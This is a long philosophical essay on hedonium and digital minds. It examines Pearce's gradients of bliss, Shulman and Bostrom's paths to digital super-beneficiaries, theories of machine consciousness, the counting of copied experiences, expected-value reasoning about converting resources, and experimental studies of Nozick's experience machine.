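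Heritability also doesn't support Pearce's view that better circumstances can't lift people above a genetic ceiling. Height is highly heritable, yet whole populations grew taller when they ate better. Twin studies compare people living in fairly similar conditions, so they can't show how happy people would be in very different ones, or how far engineers could push mood beyond the natural range. Pearce's figures of +70 and +100 describe what he hopes for, and no measurement supports them.

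### Why not make everybody blissful all the time?

Pearce argues that even if pleasure is what matters, moods should still go up and down, because animals learn and choose by finding that some outcomes feel better than others. Electrical stimulation of the reward system feels as good after two days as after two minutes, whatever else is going on, so hunger and danger no longer make any difference. Rats that can stimulate themselves this way by pressing a lever do so until they collapse. Pearce concludes that uniform bliss would destroy intelligence and motivation. It would also die out, because people in that state would have no wish to raise children.

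On this account, differences between feelings, rather than their absolute level, guide behaviour. A mind that ranges from +70 to +100 has as much room for warnings as one that ranges from −15 to +15. If the first mind spends its time evenly across its range, its average is +85, only 15% below uniform bliss at +100. Pearce's gradients would therefore let a mind look after itself with little loss of pleasure.

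Pearce allows that robots and computers might one day do everything unpleasant or dull while people enjoyed uniform bliss, since a robot can avoid acid without feeling agony. Hedonium likewise needs no intelligence if machines maintain it. His argument explains why a society of blissful people needs gradients, but it isn't a reason to think hedonium would fail.

Pearce gives another explanation for why hedonium appeals to almost no one. People expect to keep their memories, values and relationships if somebody raises their hedonic set point, but they don't expect to survive as undifferentiated bliss. He isn't sure that this should count for much, because people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it.

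### What two kinds of utilitarian would do next

Pearce disagrees with classical utilitarians about what remains to be done once nobody suffers. For them, a blissful civilisation at +85 would still not be good enough if the same matter could hold more pleasure in another form. Pearce therefore thinks they are committed to utilitronium, even if that means losing human and animal bodies. A negative utilitarian could leave the civilisation as it is.

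In an interview on HedWeb, Pearce explains that a negative utilitarian would want bliss because boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life isn't better are all forms of suffering. Getting rid of them completely would require extremely good lives.

In the same interview he accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that he uses happiness as a tiebreaker when two outcomes contain equal suffering. This seems to undermine his way of avoiding a preference for utilitronium. Neither a blissful civilisation nor a universe of utilitronium contains any suffering, so the tiebreaker favours the utilitronium, which contains more happiness. To avoid that result, Pearce has to say that extra happiness doesn't matter at all, or that the conversion would cause suffering.

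His theory doesn't protect human bodies for their own sake either. He told Raal that he would press an off-switch for all suffering if there were one, though in practice he wants the law to treat life as sacred. He also says "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". He has biological successors in mind because he doubts that digital computers can have unified conscious minds.

### Nine paths to a super-beneficiary

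Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed computers can be conscious, and they list nine ways digital minds might get more well-being from resources than humans do.

The list begins with reproduction. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind as easily as any other software, and the copy would be an adult with all the original's skills. In part of a human lifetime, a digital population could grow as much as a human population does in several centuries. This growth would add well-being under any theory of well-being that digital minds can satisfy, as long as extra lives count. If digital minds are possible, fast copying is about as certain as anything on the list.

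It's less clear that fast copying makes anyone a super-beneficiary. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary for the research group Arb Research, objects that the paper doesn't clearly separate claims about individuals from claims about groups. Shulman and Bostrom's term super-beneficiary applies to a single being, yet they list population size as a way to become one. Suppose that a million digital minds each use twice as much energy as a human and have the same well-being. Together they have a million times as much well-being as one human, but none of them is a super-beneficiary, and the group produces half as much well-being per joule as humans do.

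Mathers allows that the passage may just be in the wrong part of the paper. The objection is correct, and it matters because the case for optimised minds depends on well-being per joule, not on the number of minds. Copying still helps indirectly. Giving one person more and more energy soon stops improving their life much, whereas a civilisation that can copy minds can use the extra energy for more lives that are just as good. A large population may also have a strong joint claim to shared resources even if its members are inefficient, which is the political problem Shulman and Bostrom had in mind.

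Cost of living, unlike reproduction, directly affects efficiency, and it matters under almost any theory of well-being. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than a body. Virtual homes and journeys would also cost less than physical ones, and digital minds would be free of disease and ageing. Mathers finds little evidence in their paper that hardware will become so cheap. For digital minds to compete with bodies on energy use, computers would have to be much better than today's.

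The third path is subjective speed. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than people. On almost any theory, it seems right to measure a life by the time its owner experiences. But running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, and more near the limits of technology, so speed doesn't increase the amount of experience per joule. It does let one individual benefit from a great deal of hardware. This matters on person-affecting views, which give priority to beings who already exist. Someone with such a view may see great value in giving an existing mind a thousand more years, but none in making a thousand copies of it.

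Two paths concern pleasure, and they matter most to hedonists. The first, hedonic skew, means spending more time in the good states that minds can already reach. In humans, hunger limits the enjoyment of food, boredom and tolerance weaken most other rewards, and not everybody can enjoy higher status than others. A designer could build minds without these limits. Of all the paths, this one has the most human evidence behind it, since some people are already much happier than others in similar circumstances. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever. A hedonist could accept that, but the mind would lack the balance of different goods that some objective list theories require. Pearce's gradients suggest a solution, in which a designer lets interest in one pleasure fade just enough for another to take over.

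Hedonic range means pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel. Shulman and Bostrom call this more speculative, and support it partly by arguing that evolution had reasons to make pain more intense than pleasure. Mathers doubts that one conscious mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, because it's hard to say what would make it so. A commenter on Mathers's post suggested starting with a digital copy of a human brain and making small changes that each clearly intensified its experiences. This could show that the final mind felt more than the first, though perhaps not how much more. If all minds do have the same maximum, +100 on Pearce's scale is the same intensity as +10, and engineers can only keep people near the top of the present range.

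Under a preference theory the paths are different, and the easiest is to give minds preferences that are easily satisfied. Besides the one about the red button, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist, which is already fulfilled. If a preference is just something that helps to explain how a system behaves, this path doesn't require consciousness, so its engineering is the most secure on the list. Its ethics is less secure, because anyone who lets pointless preferences count has to regard the life of a mind with the star preference as a success, along with the life of someone who wants to count every blade of grass on Princeton's lawns and does so. Minds with more humanlike wants avoid this problem but need more computation.

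Stronger preferences are the least secure path. Economists represent what an agent wants by a utility function, *U*, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. Multiply every number by a positive constant *a* and add another constant *b*:

*V* = *a* × *U* + *b*.

Multiplying an agent's utility function by a million doesn't change its choices, so choices alone can't show that one agent wants something a million times more than another does. Some methods of comparison give every agent's preferences equal weight. This mostly rules out super-beneficiaries with superhumanly strong preferences, but it may also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. Shulman and Bostrom think that emotion or psychological complexity might help to measure how strong a preference is. Mathers replies that this gives little reason to think that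 superhumanly strong preferences are possible.

On an objective list theory, a digital mind could surpass humans in moral character and achievement as well as friendship. It could start life with perfect moral motivation and never do wrong, or pursue elaborate projects for centuries without becoming discouraged. If well-being consists in exercising one's characteristic capacities, as Aristotelians think, Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds at least to equal humans, but are less sure what radically superhuman flourishing would be. The case for superhuman knowledge and achievement is fairly secure. The case for a better life overall is weaker because, as Mathers points out, a mind built to excel at one good may neglect the others. Long memories and many friendships also take computation, so a mind rich in objective goods may produce far fewer years of life per joule than one that only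 feels pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the paths together make a fairly robust case, since the others remain open if one fails, but the paths are less independent than that suggests. Cost of living depends on efficient hardware, and so do nearly all the other paths, because a mind that is twice as happy but uses ten times as much energy produces only a fifth as much happiness per unit of energy. And if no computer can feel anything, a hedonist has no reason to follow any of these paths.

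### The best size for a mind

Mind scale, the ninth path, applies under any theory of well-being. Minds could be as small as an insect's or have more computing power than all of humanity. Larger minds need more resources and presumably have a greater capacity for welfare, so the best size depends on which of the two grows faster as minds get larger.

Let a human-sized mind cost 1 unit of energy and have 1 unit of welfare, and suppose that a mind of cost *c* has welfare *c*ᵖ. With a budget of *B*, a civilisation can run *B* ÷ *c* such minds, and their total welfare is

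(*B* ÷ *c*) × *c*ᵖ = *B* × *c*ᵖ⁻¹.

The total rises as minds get smaller if *p* is less than 1, and as they get larger if *p* is more than 1. The table shows what a million units of resources can support if a tiny mind uses a millionth of a unit and a giant one uses a million.

| How welfare grows | A trillion tiny minds | A million human-sized minds | One giant mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly than cost (*p* = 0.5) | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
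| In step with cost (*p* = 1) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Faster than cost (*p* = 1.5) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Human-sized minds don't come out ahead in any row. In the top row, tiny minds do a thousand times better. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare scales this way, insects may already have a far greater total capacity for welfare than people. In the bottom row, a civilisation would do best to put everything into one giant mind.

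Human-sized minds could be best if the curve changed direction at just the right point. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, but that a mind less than a hundredth of the human size feels nothing. The best size is then a hundredth of ours. The same budget runs a hundred million minds with 0.1 units each, for a total of ten million, which is ten times the total for human-sized minds. For human-sized minds to be best, the threshold would have to be at our own size. An optimum between the insect and the giant would not be surprising, since a mind may need a certain complexity to feel anything and gain less and less from additions after that. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that it would be a coincidence if the optimum were our own size, though less of one if the concept of well-being is itself tied to human experience.

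Even a brain of the ideal size wouldn't need a human layout. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people are as aware as sighted people and matter just as much. A designer could use that capacity for something else or save the energy. Some other mind would therefore quite likely be more efficient than ours, but nobody knows whether it would be larger or smaller.

### How much of the gain could people in bodies share?

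Shulman and Bostrom say that enhanced or uploaded humans could have some of these benefits. Uploaded people could have most of them, but only by giving up their bodies. Someone who keeps a biological body could get some of the benefits almost fully and others hardly at all.

| Path | What a person in a biological body could share |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Little, since every new body has to grow and eat |
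| Cost of living | Cheap virtual goods, but not the savings from having no body |
| Subjective speed | Almost nothing, because neurons are slow |
| Hedonic skew | Most of it, if engineers can raise set points safely |
| Hedonic range | Unknown, and it would probably take a redesigned brain |
| Inexpensive preferences | Much of it, if people came to want different things |
| Preference strength | Unknown for any kind of mind |
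| Objective goods | Longer friendships and more knowledge, within the limits of a brain |
| Mind scale | Almost nothing, because a brain can't change much in size |

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why making humans happier may cost more than making happy digital minds from scratch. Brain surgery and carefully adjusted drugs are expensive or not yet possible, and a radical change might destroy a person's identity or something else they value about being human. Both reasons apply mainly to living adults. A child born with a high set point for happiness has no earlier self to lose, and the child's own children could inherit the change without further treatment. Pearce's genetic approach therefore avoids much of the difficulty, but it is slow. On HedWeb he expects suffering to last at least several more centuries, partly because many parents will keep having children without editing their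 genes.

Some invented numbers show how far happier bodies could catch up. Suppose that the average human mood is now +3 on Pearce's scale, that engineering could raise it to +85, and that digital minds could stay at +100. Treat the scale as one on which +100 is ten times as good as +10. Suppose also that the energy for one year in a human body could support 120 years of digital life, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. That energy then yields 3 units of well-being in a person of today, 85 in an engineered one and

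120 × 100 = 12,000

in digital minds. A future that used all its energy on people like us would have 0.025% of the well-being it could have had. With engineered people it would have 0.7%.

If computers only matched the brain and farming wasted nothing, the advantage of digital life would be five to one instead of 120 to one. Digital minds would yield 500 units, and a future of engineered people would have 17% of the achievable well-being, compared with 0.6% for people of today. Under either set of assumptions, a better mood makes life in human bodies about 28 times as good. Most of the remaining gap comes from the energy that bodies use.

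## Would minds stripped down to pleasure be conscious, and how would they be counted?

Every figure so far for the well-being of digital minds assumes that they feel something. This assumption is less certain for hedonium than for a copied human brain, because Bostrom's version has no memory, perception, language or executive function (planning and self-control). The AI that makes hedonium relies on its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the AI could fill galaxies with hardware that feels nothing and not detect the mistake.

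### What pleasure can do without

People can lose any one of these faculties and still feel. Tononi and Koch (2008) point out that dreamers are conscious while almost cut off from their surroundings. Planning and self-control are also weak in dreams. People with severe amnesia still enjoy a meal, and babies are presumably happy before they can talk. But each of these cases removes one or two faculties and leaves the rest of the brain running, and nobody has shown that a reward circuit feels anything on its own.

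Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives a reason to doubt that minds stripped down to pleasure would be conscious. He treats perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain's guesses about them serve mainly to keep the body alive. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on these guesses, which would explain why they feel good or bad. A reward circuit without a body would have no bodily signals to interpret. A designer could give it a simulated body, but that would take extra computing.

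Removing the other faculties also makes it harder to test whether hedonium is conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, observe that all scientific tests of consciousness ultimately rest on what people report or do. Hedonium can't report anything. Engineers could connect it to a module that talks and ask how it feels, but the answer would come from a larger system, which might be conscious even if the original circuit wasn't.

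### Could a computer feel bliss?

According to functionalism, consciousness depends on how a system works, not on its material. Computational functionalists go further and hold that running the right computation is enough. In a well-known argument for functionalism, surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every input just as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes. It would be odd if experience vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or if it faded while the person went on describing bright colours. So the silicon brain is probably conscious too.

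Seth replies that such parts may be impossible to build. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so silicon neurons would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. These are good reasons to doubt that engineers could copy a brain part by part, but they count against hedonium only if pleasure depends on such details.

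Even if computation is enough for consciousness, it has to be the right computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) assumes computational functionalism and lists indicators of consciousness to look for in an AI system. The list draws on six neuroscientific theories, as Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* explains. Global workspace theory, one of the six, links consciousness to many specialised modules sharing information through a single system, and a lone reward circuit has no other modules to share with. Higher-order theories, on which a feeling is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as having it, would require some self-monitoring. Under a theory that requires only feedback loops, a designer could remove almost everything else. Someone who thinks a digital mind could feel pleasure can therefore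 still doubt that Bostrom's stripped-down version would.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine 13 views of consciousness in one statistical model. For each view, they start with a probability that a system is conscious and adjust it using some of 206 indicators, which range from carbon chemistry to performance on visual puzzles. They then weight the results by how plausible experts find each view. The evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, though not decisively. It counted much more strongly against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly favoured it in chickens.

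Hedonium would probably do worse than the language models by Shiller and colleagues' criteria, because it lacks two of the features they look for, intelligence and a model of itself. But intelligence may be only evidence of consciousness rather than a requirement for it, in which case a designer could remove the intelligence and keep the feeling.

### Life and wiring

Biological naturalism, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the boundary around them, which a computer doesn't do, and Seth thinks experience depends on this process of staying alive. On his view, simulating the process wouldn't be enough, just as simulating rain doesn't make anything wet.

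If Seth is right, ordinary computronium would produce no pleasure, and hedonium would have to be alive or at least much more lifelike than a computer. Living brains kept without bodies would be only about five times as energy-efficient as whole humans, unless pleasure needs much less than a whole brain.

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of the view. On one, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still feel nothing. They argue that no experiment could support this version. If doctors replaced part of a patient's brain with an equivalent chip, the patient would go on reporting the same experiences, and anyone who accepts this version would have to disregard those reports. The version could still be true, and for the same reason the builders of hedonium could never rule it out.

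According to the other version, living tissue processes information in ways that no machine can. Experiments can test this, but its defenders need to find a process that is unique to life and necessary for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig think they have not yet done so. For instance, brains vary continuously while computers work in discrete steps, but hurricanes also vary continuously, and computers can still reproduce their size, speed and eye. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises the possibility that consciousness requires the brain's style of computation but not its material, in which case the right artificial hardware might be enough.

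Hardware also matters in integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by Φ (phi), a quantity that depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections that shares its title with Butlin and colleagues' report, describes three systems that compute the same function but differ in Φ because their causal structures differ. In *Consciousness* (2014), the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that only the physical machine counts, so a perfect simulation of a brain would no more be conscious than a simulated star would bend space.

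*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies this to ordinary computers, which would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software they run. But silicon with a causal structure like a brain's would be conscious. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* that the theory may allow engineers to design systems with as much consciousness as they like. Hedonium would then be possible, but only with the right physical wiring, whatever program it ran.

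### The smallest mind that would count

A designer who wants the most pleasure per joule will look for the smallest system that qualifies as conscious under a given theory. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) showed how small such a system could be in *Consciousness & the small network argument*.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| Feedback between neurons | 2 |
| A loop of perception and action, as in a thermostat | 2 |
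| Neurons firing in synchrony | 3 |
| Competing signals that settle into a stable state | 7 |
| Loosely linked clusters with many internal states | 9 |

Few people would call any of these networks conscious. Adding attention takes only a few more neurons. Requiring many neurons doesn't help either, since ten billion in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no likelier to be conscious than three. Herzog and colleagues conclude that these theories describe conditions that are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The problem remains in the model by Shiller and colleagues, who write that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every view in it.

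The gap does little harm when researchers study people, who have whatever else consciousness requires. It matters far more for hedonium. If seven neurons could feel as much pleasure as a person, the power that runs a brain's 100 billion neurons could run 14 billion such networks. An AI with a slightly loose theory of consciousness would have every reason to build them, because they would seem to produce so much pleasure for so little power.

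One response is to accept that small networks are conscious, but only very slightly. Seven neurons might then contain only seven neurons' worth of pleasure, so the apparent efficiency might disappear. But suppose two three-neuron networks each have their own experience, and somebody connects them. Herzog and colleagues ask whether there would now be one experience, two, or some new set. They see no obvious reason why adding conscious parts should produce a single experience like ours.

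Pearce's doubt about digital minds concerns the same problem. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, but the person has one experience of the ball. Pearce doubts that an ordinary computer could bind its separate operations together in this way. Even if every transistor felt something, there would be many separate feelings and no single mind enjoying a life. Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers, but allows for unified minds in silicon that is wired differently. There is no agreed test for unity, so Pearce's doubt is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that digital bliss is impossible.

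### Could there be pleasure about nothing?

Stuart Armstrong argues that a pleasure state copied without its context might have no content, which he calls hedonium's semantic problem. His crudest example is a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it is ultimately happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe a universe of agony, because nothing else in it determines which of the two it is about.

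Armstrong thinks that a mind's symbols get their meaning from a world, real or virtual, where the mind can make predictions and check them. Suppose the blissful state includes a belief that life is about to get even better. If the state runs identically a trillion times, that belief is either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that it still counts as an expectation. Similarly, a mind that savours its happiest memory must be able to store and retrieve memories. A designer who restored these abilities and a world to use them in would end up with a population of agents who have varied lives and happen to be extremely happy.

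This is more convincing for hopes and memories than for simple pleasures. Enjoying a warm bath doesn't seem to require a story about the future, and a rat can presumably do it. But functionalists have a similar problem even with simple pleasures. On their view, a state is pleasure because of what it does, such as leading an animal to seek more of the same. If a circuit has nothing to seek and no way to act, it's hard to see what makes its state pleasure rather than pain. The designer could solve this by keeping some learning and choice, which would make hedonium more like Pearce's gradients of bliss and less like a single, unchanging state of peak pleasure.

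### Counting copies

If the bliss is real, there is still the question of how to count it. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm, since it would add no pain to the world. Bostrom also thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible human brain state already exists somewhere. If identical states shared one experience, nobody could ever add any pain or pleasure.

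The only writer Bostrom found who argued that two identical brains share one experience was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines surgeons swapping matching pieces of two identical brains until the brains have changed places. At no point does either person seem to move, so he concludes that each was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two matching experiences throughout, whatever we decide about which person has which.

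If Zuboff were right, filling the universe with copies of one perfect moment would be pointless. That would do little to strengthen the case for keeping human bodies, though, because the designer could make each copy slightly different. Giving each of 10⁵⁸ minds its own serial number takes only 193 bits, although the minds would have to be able to feel the differences.

Bostrom imagines slicing every wire in a computer lengthwise to find out when one mind becomes two. As long as current can still cross between the halves, there is one computer. Once insulation separates them, each half can respond to different inputs independently, and there are two computers with two experiences. Thicker wires don't produce more experience, and neither does duplicating each component if the signals merge again after every step. This limits one of the shortcuts in *Superintelligence*, where many minds share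 most of their machinery, because identical minds that shared all of it would be a single mind.

Bostrom argues that a computer could contain a fraction of an experience. His example is a computer with unreliable parts that happens to get every step right. If the parts were completely random, the computer would only be imitating the program by luck, and he sees no sharp point at which experience stops as parts become less reliable. He suggests that the computer in his example might contain 0.85 of an experience, which would feel just like a whole one. Counting experiences in fractions could reduce the gains from low-energy computing, because chips that use very little energy per switch are more vulnerable to random errors from heat.

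### Faster minds and looped moments

Speed raises a similar problem. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether the time that matters for welfare is clock time or felt time. A computer that ran a minute of bliss a thousand times faster would finish it in 0.06 seconds. If it repeated this for one minute by the clock, it would produce a thousand minutes of bliss if felt time counts, but only one if clock time does.

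If pleasure is measured by clock time, a mind that ran a thousand times more slowly would need a thousandth of the computing per second, yet each second would count for just as much. Oddly, the best hedonium would then hardly run at all. Measuring time as the mind experiences it seems more plausible.

Bostrom's argument about copies also applies to a looped moment. He points out that if repeats didn't count, your brain might stop producing experience because it had entered a series of states that some other brain had already been through. A one-second loop of bliss that runs for a year would therefore contain about 31.5 million seconds of bliss, though someone who values variety may not value the repetition much.

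There are limits to how little computation the loop could use. Herzog and colleagues note that researchers often assume a stimulus takes several hundred milliseconds to become conscious, so a loop that covered only a few milliseconds of brain activity might contain no experience. Playing back a recording might not produce experience either, because Bostrom's account of copying suggests that a mind must be able to respond differently to different inputs, and a recording always plays the same way. There is a similar doubt about the lookup tables in his later scenario.

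### A 1% chance of a very large gain

Nobody has to be confident that digital minds are conscious to favour making them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are, and that in this case they get a million times as much well-being from a joule as a human body does, which would take computers far better than conventional chips. If a human body yields 1 unit per joule, the expected yield of digital minds is

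0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

Digital minds are ahead by 10,000 to 1, and would still be ahead at any chance above one in a million.

The 1% has to apply to the particular design. The median estimate of 90% in Caviola and Saad's survey was for computers in general, not for a bare reward circuit, and the chance of consciousness probably falls as designers remove more. But expected value can favour the most doubtful design. If a detailed copy of a human brain has a 50% chance of being conscious and is 100 times as efficient as a body, its expected yield is 50 times a body's. The seven-neuron network, with its 14-billion-fold gain, would have an expected yield of 14,000 times a body's even if its chance of being conscious were one in a million. Someone who maximises expected value will keep choosing smaller and stranger minds unless the chance of consciousness falls faster than the efficiency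 rises.

If a civilisation accepts the 1% calculation and converts everything, including human bodies, there is a 99% chance that it ends all experience. In that case, the machines would keep running, and any that still had language might produce reports of happiness, but nobody would be left to enjoy the future or notice the mistake.

The expected value still looks so good because it averages two very different outcomes. Minds of the same design are either all conscious or all not, so the civilisation gets either a million units per joule or nothing, never anything close to the average of 10,000. The average would be a good forecast if each of a trillion digital minds had its own independent 1% chance of being conscious, because about ten billion of them would then almost certainly be conscious.

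Keeping a share *h* of the energy for human bodies guarantees that some experience continues. Total well-being per joule of the whole budget, *W*, is *h* + 1,000,000 × (1 − *h*) if digital minds are conscious, and *h* if they aren't. The best *h* depends on how much weight a planner gives to very large totals.

| What the planner maximises on average | Best share for human bodies | Expected well-being per joule |
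|---|---|---|
| *W* | 0% | 10,000 |
| The square root of *W* | about 1% | about 9,900 |
| The logarithm of *W* | about 99% | about 100 |

On the linear view in the top row, a planner would gain little even from first finding out whether digital minds are conscious, because certain knowledge would raise the expected yield only from 10,000 to 10,000.99. The bottom row assumes that doubling total well-being is equally valuable from any starting point. The best split then almost exactly matches the probabilities, with 1% of the energy going to digital minds, and a larger efficiency gain would hardly change it.

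Even on the linear view, keeping a small human reserve would sacrifice little and would protect against being wrong about which minds are conscious. The planner could also guard against particular mistakes by making some minds from living tissue and others from silicon with a high Φ. But humans are the safest choice because every theory here counts them as conscious: they are alive and unified, with memory and perception intact.

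## Is pleasure all that would make such a future good?

Even if hedonium would feel bliss and every copy would count, making as much of it as possible would give the best future only if nothing but pleasure makes a future good. Hedonists believe this, and their arguments are better than the strangeness of the conclusion suggests.

### The case for hedonism

*Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, tries to build a whole ethical system on experiences of pleasure and pain. It argues that we directly observe goodness when we feel pleasure and badness when we feel pain, even though goodness seems impossible to investigate the way scientists investigate heat. Someone who burns a hand, for example, doesn't need a theory to find out that the pain is bad. Other supposed goods, such as knowledge, seem to lack this support. A person can know the boiling point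 of lead without noticing anything good about knowing it.

Hedonists can also point out that most goods seem worthless to someone who never experiences them. In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) recalls Aristotle's example of a virtuous person who sleeps through their entire life, a life nobody would envy. Friendship, knowledge and success also usually bring pleasure, so a hedonist can explain their appeal with a single good, while other theories need several.

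Kraut agrees that only experience contributes to well-being, but he denies that pleasure is the only good part of experience. If someone could give us the pleasure of a concert without the sound, we would be deeply disappointed. A person absorbed in a painting notices colours, wonders what the artist meant and feels several emotions at once, and Kraut thinks the value lies in all of this together. He calls this view experientialism. An experientialist could welcome a digital mind that listens to Bach, but would see little value in Bostrom's hedonium, which has no perception or memory. The argument from observation doesn't refute Kraut, because it supports the claim that pleasure is good but not the claim that everything else is worthless.

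### Would you plug in?

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his later version, in which the choice is for life and nobody outside needs your help.

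Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into an "experience machine" that could give them any experience they wanted, and for good reasons. They want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in the machine's tank is "an indeterminate blob". They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. If they are right, more matters than how a life feels from the inside.

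For decades philosophers mostly relied on their own reactions to Nozick's story. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) had first-year marketing and philosophy students each read one of seven versions of it. In one version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. The students had to say which life would be better for him from now on.

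The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the story in 2010 by telling students, in groups of 24, that their lives so far had been a simulation and asking whether they wanted to leave it. If they left, one group would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and another as multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that people who chose the machine for Boris might care about reality but care about pleasure more. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and presented it to 81 people online. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered Americans a much more enjoyable life in a machine, which they would enter permanently. Some also read that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

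| Study | Choice | Share who chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | What is best for Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 2017 | What is best for Boris, with equal pleasure | 10% |
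| Weijers, 2018 | A permanent place in a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 68% |

### How much of the refusal is attachment to the status quo?

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard's results suggest that it matters, because 12 of 24 students turned down a real and luxurious life in Monaco, though that is a small sample. In a further group, 59% stayed in the machine after learning only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew. Basil Smith got 71% with a similar question and a more varied sample from two countries, so the effect isn't confined to De Brigard's students.

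Weijers's experiments give a rough idea of the size of the status quo bias. Support for the machine was roughly 40 percentage points higher in the Boris story than in Nozick's original. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to a clearer story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change was aimed purely at the status quo bias, but choosing for a stranger probably weakens it too, so the bias may account for 12 to 24 points. Since 84% refused Nozick's offer, the bias may explain between a seventh and just under a third of the refusals.

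Many other people refused Nozick's machine without accepting the terms of the story. About a third of those who turned it down gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested whether philosophical training prevents such mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made them, compared with 39% of other people.

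Smith explained De Brigard's results differently. Anyone who left the simulation would lose everyone they knew, and it isn't irrational to mind that. The 2018 experiment supports him, since 26% more of the participants accepted the machine when refusing it no longer meant staying with their families. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers concludes that people care more about continuing to experience their relationships than about reality. But even with no family in reality to stay for, 32% refused the machine, which would have given them more pleasure.

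Rowland's finding that 90% of people chose reality is weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks, because of what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so anyone who thinks there is the slightest chance that reality matters should choose it. The result therefore shows that few people are certain that hedonism is true, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality. The Internet Encyclopedia also criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. This matters less, because he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

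Together, the experiments do little to refute hedonism, but they don't support it either. They also test hedonium only indirectly. If engineers made hedonium from an uninhabited planet, nobody would have to leave home or abandon a family, so those attachments wouldn't be reasons against it. But even the people who entered these machines were promised adventures, choices and familiar faces, none of which hedonium has.

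Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that people are more willing to accept artificial pleasure when they can stay in touch with reality. Only 29% would use an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without altering what they perceived. According to an article posted by Societas, 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities.

### The man with the electrodes

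The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart described something closer to hedonium in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He had read about the lever-pressing rats and imagined a bald man of the future with one electrode for the pleasure of sex, another for eating and another for drinking. The man does a full day's work and then spends a few contented hours at the switch, with no ill effects. Smart thought a pure hedonist would have to say that a society of such people is what we have been striving for.

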